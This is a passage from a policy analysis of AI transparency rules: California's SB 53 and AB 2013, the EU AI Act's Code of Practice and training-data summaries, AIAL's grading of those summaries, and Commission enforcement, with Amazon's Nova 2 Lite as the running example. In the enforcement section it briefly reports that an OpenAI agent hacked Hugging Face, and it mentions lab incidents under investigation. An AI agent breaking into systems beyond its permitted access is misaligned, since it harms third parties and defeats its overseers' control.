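The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't comment on investigations or confirm whether there was one. In November the office sued OpenAI, and its accusation is broader than the Midas Project's, which concerned a single release.

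Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. He has a point, but the complaint also shows that a watchdog that catches a large developer ignoring its framework can now point to a breach of the law, without having to argue that the framework misled customers.

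In its framework, Amazon promised to publish information about its evaluations with each frontier model launch. The attorney general could enforce this promise if Amazon trains a model above SB 53's threshold and includes the promise in the framework it publishes under that law. Nova 2 Lite is probably below the threshold.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright explain how a provider can comply with Article 53, and the one on safety and security does the same for Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk.

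Signing the Code changes how a provider shows that it complies with the Act, but not what the Act requires. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, though. If a provider broke the Code, the Commission would still have to show that it had broken the Act.

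A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Commission suggests, for example, that the provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The provider can also expect more requests for information, because the Commission will know less about what it does. It loses some convenience and predictability by not signing, but still has all the same duties.

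Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code and were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

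The Code's copyright chapter requires signatories to provide a point of contact. As a signatory, AWS gives an email address in the Nova 2 Lite card for rightsholders' complaints about its commitments under that chapter. An author who thinks Amazon has ignored her opt-out can write to that address. If the reply is unsatisfactory, she can't sue Amazon for breaking the Code, but she can complain to the AI Office or sue under copyright law.

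If the letting agency builds its own complaint sorter, it can ask Amazon for information under Article 53, so the transparency chapter may be more useful to it. The article sets no deadline, but signatories promise to answer such requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The agency could ask how well the filters work in Polish and expect a reply in that time, though not necessarily a precise figure.

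The public gets less from the Code. Signatories give most of the documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on their models, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. The Code calls for public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports only where the summaries are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Does liability make companies vaguer?

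Companies can respond to liability by publishing less, or by publishing statements that nobody can prove false. AWS risks little by writing that its models "perform well", but its figure of 95.8% could turn out to be wrong. Courts tend to dismiss vague praise as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on. The FTC would have had a harder case against Workado if the company had called its detector "highly accurate".

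The less sure a company is of a precise figure, the more liability discourages it from publishing that figure. Suppose a precise figure brings in $100,000 of extra sales and a false one costs $1 million in penalties. Publishing the figure pays only if the chance that it is false is below 10%. A company that has tested its model properly can easily be that confident. The penalty therefore deters companies that are guessing, and customers lose little when those guesses go unpublished.

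Companies can also protect themselves by being more precise. Workado might have avoided trouble if it had said that its detector was 98% accurate on academic writing, assuming that was true, and that it hadn't tested other kinds of text. This would also have been more useful to customers. AWS could similarly publish the safe-response rate and the number of prompts for each language. A low score in Polish would create no liability as long as it was accurate.

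Silence also carries legal risks, since omissions can be deceptive. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends this idea, arguing that a company may deceive customers if it steers a model's answers in ways they wouldn't reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law, but that truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent the deception. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the concern as being about "undisclosed objectives". The proposal is partly an attack on state AI laws such as Colorado's, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces it to an executive order. Still, a company that took it seriously would have a reason to explain more about how it shapes its models.

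Vague statements can also be used against a provider in court. Florida's complaint cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of the alleged deception. A court may well decide that this is puffery, but OpenAI has to pay lawyers to make that argument, and a company with detailed evidence of its testing would be better able to defend itself.

The objection is much stronger for promises about the future, because a company can check a test result before publishing it but can't know what it will want to do with a model it hasn't built. If the law holds it to every sentence of its framework, its lawyers will prefer "we may consider additional safeguards" to "we will apply these four safeguards before release". A company could also write a short framework to satisfy the statute and keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Other companies will have noticed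 that OpenAI, in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, relied on its own reading of wording that it admitted was ambiguous.

Lawmakers can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, so that a company can't escape liability by leaving out the difficult parts. SB 53 does this only partly, because it lists the topics but lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Courts could also interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with standard contracts. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to fix the ambiguous sentence before it released the model.

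## Did providers disclose more once the law required it?

AI companies published much more about their training data once the EU could fine them for not disclosing it. But most of the large companies' summaries are too vague for an author to learn whether a model was trained on her work, and more than a third of the models that seem to need a summary don't have one. California's laws have so far produced less information that the public can use.

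### Nova 2 Lite before and after

Amazon should have had a training-data summary ready when it released Nova 2 Lite in December 2025. In May 2026, the model's AWS card still described the training data in one general phrase and didn't mention a summary. The summary Amazon eventually published is dated 27 July 2026, almost eight months after the release and six days before the Commission could start fining providers.

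The summary was last updated on 27 July, so Amazon could have published an earlier version, but it probably didn't. On a separate, undated page about the same model, AIAL recorded that it couldn't find any summary. These documents are hard to find, so AIAL may have missed one, but there is no evidence of an earlier version.

The summary covers much more than the card. It deals separately with public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data, and with how Amazon processed them. AIAL, which assessed the summary on 4 August, found no list of the large public datasets Amazon used, so an author who knows that a public dataset contains her book still can't find out whether Amazon used that dataset. AIAL also thought many of the descriptions were too general for the EU's template.

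### The EU template

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must use the template, which has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the types of data and their rough size.

In the second part, providers must name all the large public datasets they used, describe the private ones, and state whether they trained the model on data from users of any of their products. For scraped data, they must name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the dates of collection, describe the content, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The third part covers data processing, including what providers did to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

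A provider must publish the summary by the day it releases the model, both in a clearly visible place on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference.

The Commission asked for less detail about some sources to protect trade secrets. Open Future, a European think tank that had drafted its own version of the template, thought the Commission had conceded too much. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it objected that providers can give broad ranges instead of precise amounts. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". According to the website *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are both in that range. A model in it could have trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.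 For two models of the same size, that is a ninefold difference in training compute, so the range does little to show whether a model falls under the EU's stricter rules.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

Most of what is known about the quality of the summaries comes from AIAL. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), an academic conference paper, presents AIAL's method, which produces two grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can access it and understand it well enough to act on it.

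In their *Methodology* (2026), they break these qualities down into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address that isn't just its general one. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much a missing answer would matter:

*score = 100 × points earned, after weighting / maximum possible points*

The minimum score is 95 for an A+, 80 for a B+, 60 for a C+, 50 for a C and 40 for a D+. Anything under 25 is an F. Nova 2 Lite got a C+ for both transparency (71.9) and usefulness (62.3), though its usefulness score was only 2.3 points above the cutoff.

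| Part of Amazon's summary | Completeness | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 84% | 82% | 100% |
| Public datasets | 55% | 51% | 44% |
| Private datasets | 64% | 78% | 100% |
| Scraped data | 59% | 77% | 40% |
| User data | 42% | 45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 49% | 78% | 59% |
| Data processing | 17% | 80% | 79% |
| Whole summary, including its presentation | 60% | 72% | 62% |

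The completeness column is the most informative because completeness is one of four components of transparency, and high scores on the other three can hide a low completeness score. Amazon earned only 17% of the completeness points for data processing, but the section still got 80% for transparency because what Amazon wrote was clear and consistent.

The correctness scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Blankvoort and colleagues can't see the training data and assume that a statement is true unless something in the summary contradicts it. A company could score well with invented answers if they didn't contradict each other. Unlike AIAL, the Commission can demand the evidence behind a summary.

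Some of the questions also go beyond the law, such as whether links still work after the document is exported. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights by discussion and admit that they are subjective. They regard a low-quality summary as a possible breach of Article 53, which is fair as long as readers don't treat a C grade as proof of one.

The sections on public datasets and scraped data matter most to authors, and they have the two lowest usefulness scores. AIAL gave both zero for accessibility. Amazon's section on user data, which may matter to many more people, got zero for clarity. AWS promises not to train its models on what Bedrock customers type, but the template covers every service a provider runs, and Amazon also has a shop, a voice assistant and a video service. Shoppers could have learned something from a clear answer in this section that they can't learn from the service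 card.

The letting agency in Warsaw gains very little from these summaries. The template requires providers to state how much text they used for training, but not how much was in each language, so even a perfect summary might not show how much Polish text the model was trained on.

### How many providers have published

In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, AIAL's researchers couldn't find any training data summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that well-funded companies should be able to publish summaries, since smaller ones had. The number of summaries rose quickly after that.

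| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models thought to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| March | None from the leading developers | |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| 21 August | 44 | |
| Early December | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and *Discovered Public Summaries*, and the latest figures come from its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

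The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of models without one rose from 34% in early August to 37% in December. Companies keep releasing models, some with summaries and some without. Eleven of the 36 summaries that AIAL found after 21 August are for older Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 from 2023, and aren't due until August 2027. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these early, but they don't reduce the number of overdue summaries.

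AIAL calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and the list could be too long or too short. Some of the 46 models may not need their own summary. Google, which accounts for 14 of them, uses one document for a whole family of models. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows a shared summary only if the content would be identical for each model and the provider specifies which models it covers. OpenAI's statement seems to conflict with these conditions because it covers models that don't exist yet.

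AIAL may also have missed some documents. Its researchers complained in August that they had found several by accident, and that OpenAI kept its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. But Alibaba and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, are on neither list, so the true number of missing summaries could well be higher than 46.

AIAL couldn't find a summary for any of the four recent IBM models or two Writer models on its list, even though these companies had the two highest scores on the Stanford index. IBM has disclosed far more about its data than Amazon has, so a missing summary doesn't show that a company is secretive. A company without one may still be breaking the law, because voluntary disclosure in another format doesn't satisfy Article 53.

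Amazon isn't finished either. AIAL lists its speech model, Nova 2 Sonic, as missing a summary.

### The grades

AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Small developers and public projects did best. Pleias, a French startup, got A+ for both qualities, and the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France were close behind. Most of the top group train on open or licensed data and say so in their marketing, so they have little to lose by listing their sources. They had the same reason to disclose as IBM and would probably have published much of this without the law.

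OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and ByteDance got C+ or C for transparency, and D+ or D for usefulness. Google did slightly better. Amazon's summary for Nova 2 Lite got two C+ grades, better than any summary from these companies or from Microsoft, whose Phi-4 got the only F. Amazon did better than its middling score on the Stanford index would have suggested, though its competitors' grades were low.

Two other models, Bielik and PLLuM, were built for Polish and got B+ for transparency and C+ for usefulness. PLLuM comes from Poland's digital ministry. The letting agency could add both to its test, though good documentation of the data doesn't prove that a model can sort complaints.

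AIAL's researchers described the common faults in August, when they had assessed 38 summaries. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which version. Its operators update it periodically, so without the version nobody can check whether a page was in it. No provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the template requires a list of domains. Some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers, and site owners need those names to block them.

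Microsoft wrote in its summary that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, but didn't say whether it used them for the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material. None of the summaries named the data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries don't name the sites it scraped.

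### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the companies included developers that hadn't published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright, but she didn't name them.

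The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models additional questions about safety: how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. These are among the subjects on which companies gave the least detail in their voluntary reports. The law now requires them to answer, but they give their answers to the Commission, not the public.

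If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. The AI Office has set up a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, as well as a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An author could use the complaint tool to report a missing summary.

By early December, nobody had reported a fine or a formal finding against a provider over its summary, and AIAL said the AI Office was still investigating. Four months isn't long for such a case. A draft procedure would give the Commission up to ten years to impose fines, because each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

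Staff may be a bigger constraint than time. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it has had more urgent work than checking lists of domains. Days before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to fix their own problems and said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described such incidents as the first real test of the rules. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

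This order of priorities is sensible, but a provider with a vague summary can reasonably guess that it isn't near the top of the list.

### AWS's page for California

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish facts about their training data since January 2026. AWS probably published its *Generative AI Development Disclosure* in response. The page doesn't mention the act, but it addresses most of the act's topics and uses one of the act's legal terms, "aggregate consumer information", which AWS would have little other reason to use.

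AWS wrote one page for all its generative AI services. A reader who wants to know about Nova 2 Lite would find these answers:

| Question | AWS's answer |
|---|---|
| What kinds of data did Amazon use? | It "may" use licensed, proprietary, synthetic, open-source and publicly available data, including scraped web pages |
| How much? | Thousands to trillions of data points, depending on the model or service |
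| When did Amazon collect it? | Since before 2022, and it is still collecting |
| Does it include copyrighted work? | It may |
| Does it include personal information? | In some cases |

None of these answers is specific to Nova 2 Lite. The top of the range for the amount of data is about a billion times the bottom, so the range could describe almost any AI product. The only model AWS names on the page is Nova Premier, as an example of safety testing. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, on another of the company's websites, has nearly the same text, which is further evidence that Amazon didn't write the text with a particular model in mind.

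The page discloses a few things that the service card does not. AWS says that its data may include copyrighted work and personal information, and it explicitly mentions synthetic and scraped data. These are real admissions, but an author would already have assumed all of this.

Nobody has established whether a single page covering every service satisfies AB 2013. The act provides for no regulator and no penalty, so AWS risked little by writing as generally as it could.

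### SB 53 in its first year

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has been in force for eleven months. In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a long guide to implementing it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check their claims.

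The major developers already published safety frameworks before the law required them, so the frameworks now online aren't good evidence of the law's effect. The law added a duty to follow the frameworks, and the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on that duty.

Singer and colleagues conclude that further measures to govern advanced AI should follow SB 53. They recommend that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some basic choices are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

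Outsiders can verify very little so far, because they can't see the incident reports or the training compute that determines whether the law covers a model. The public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported until the state publishes its first summary.

After finishing their work on the guide, several contributors joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports. They clearly know the subject, but it's better to read the guide as advice from people close to the system than as an independent audit.

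### Was it the law?

The legal duty alone did little to increase disclosure. It applied from August 2025, but that autumn several major providers released new models without meeting the template's requirements. Open Future complained about this in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, pointing out that these companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice. The leading developers ignored a clear obligation for seven months, while the Commission had no power to fine them.

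They started to publish as that power approached. Google, Meta and Microsoft had summaries out by early July, and Amazon followed at the end of the month. On 21 August, AIAL had found no summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance, Nvidia or Midjourney. Three days later, the AI Office sent its requests, some of them to companies that hadn't published the form, and by December AIAL had found summaries from all five. The timing suggests that the requests may have prompted some of them to publish, but AIAL may have overlooked some summaries earlier, and nobody outside the Commission knows which companies received a request.

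Press attention is the main competing explanation. Euractiv and Tech Policy Press both covered the missing summaries in early March, and companies may have wanted to avoid more stories like these. The effects of the press and the law are difficult to separate, partly because the missing summaries became a story when companies were defying a legal duty. Researchers had criticised the same companies' silence about training data for years with little result.

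Lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose less. This helps explain why the new summaries leave out the disputed sources, but it is a poor explanation for why companies published the summaries.

New releases explain part of the rise in the total, but not Nova 2 Lite's summary. Amazon published it eight months after releasing the model, in a format that only EU law requires. In 2025, Amazon had declined to give the Stanford researchers most of the information they requested about its training data. I very much doubt it would have published this summary without the AI Act.

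Amazon had to describe the training data for the same model under both the EU's law and California's AB 2013, and it disclosed more in the EU. The EU has a mandatory template for each model, a regulator and large fines, while AB 2013 has none of these, so the comparison can't show which of these differences led Amazon to disclose more. The restaurant grades in Los Angeles suggest that a standard format can achieve a lot by itself, but the EU's template had existed for months before the large companies used it.

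The law has done much more to increase the quantity of disclosure than to improve its quality. The developers with the best grades mostly had reasons to be open already, and the companies that had kept quiet mostly filled in the form with generalities. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies like these often miss their aims because lawmakers give too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The EU's template is more specific than most and includes a list of scraped domains that authors could search. Providers have left that list out, and none has yet paid a fine for it.

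Summaries for models released before August 2025 are due in August 2027, which will provide a cleaner test of the law's effect. By then, these models will have no launches and probably few headlines to prompt their developers to publish. If another wave of summaries appears in the last weeks of July, it will be hard to attribute it to anything but the deadline.
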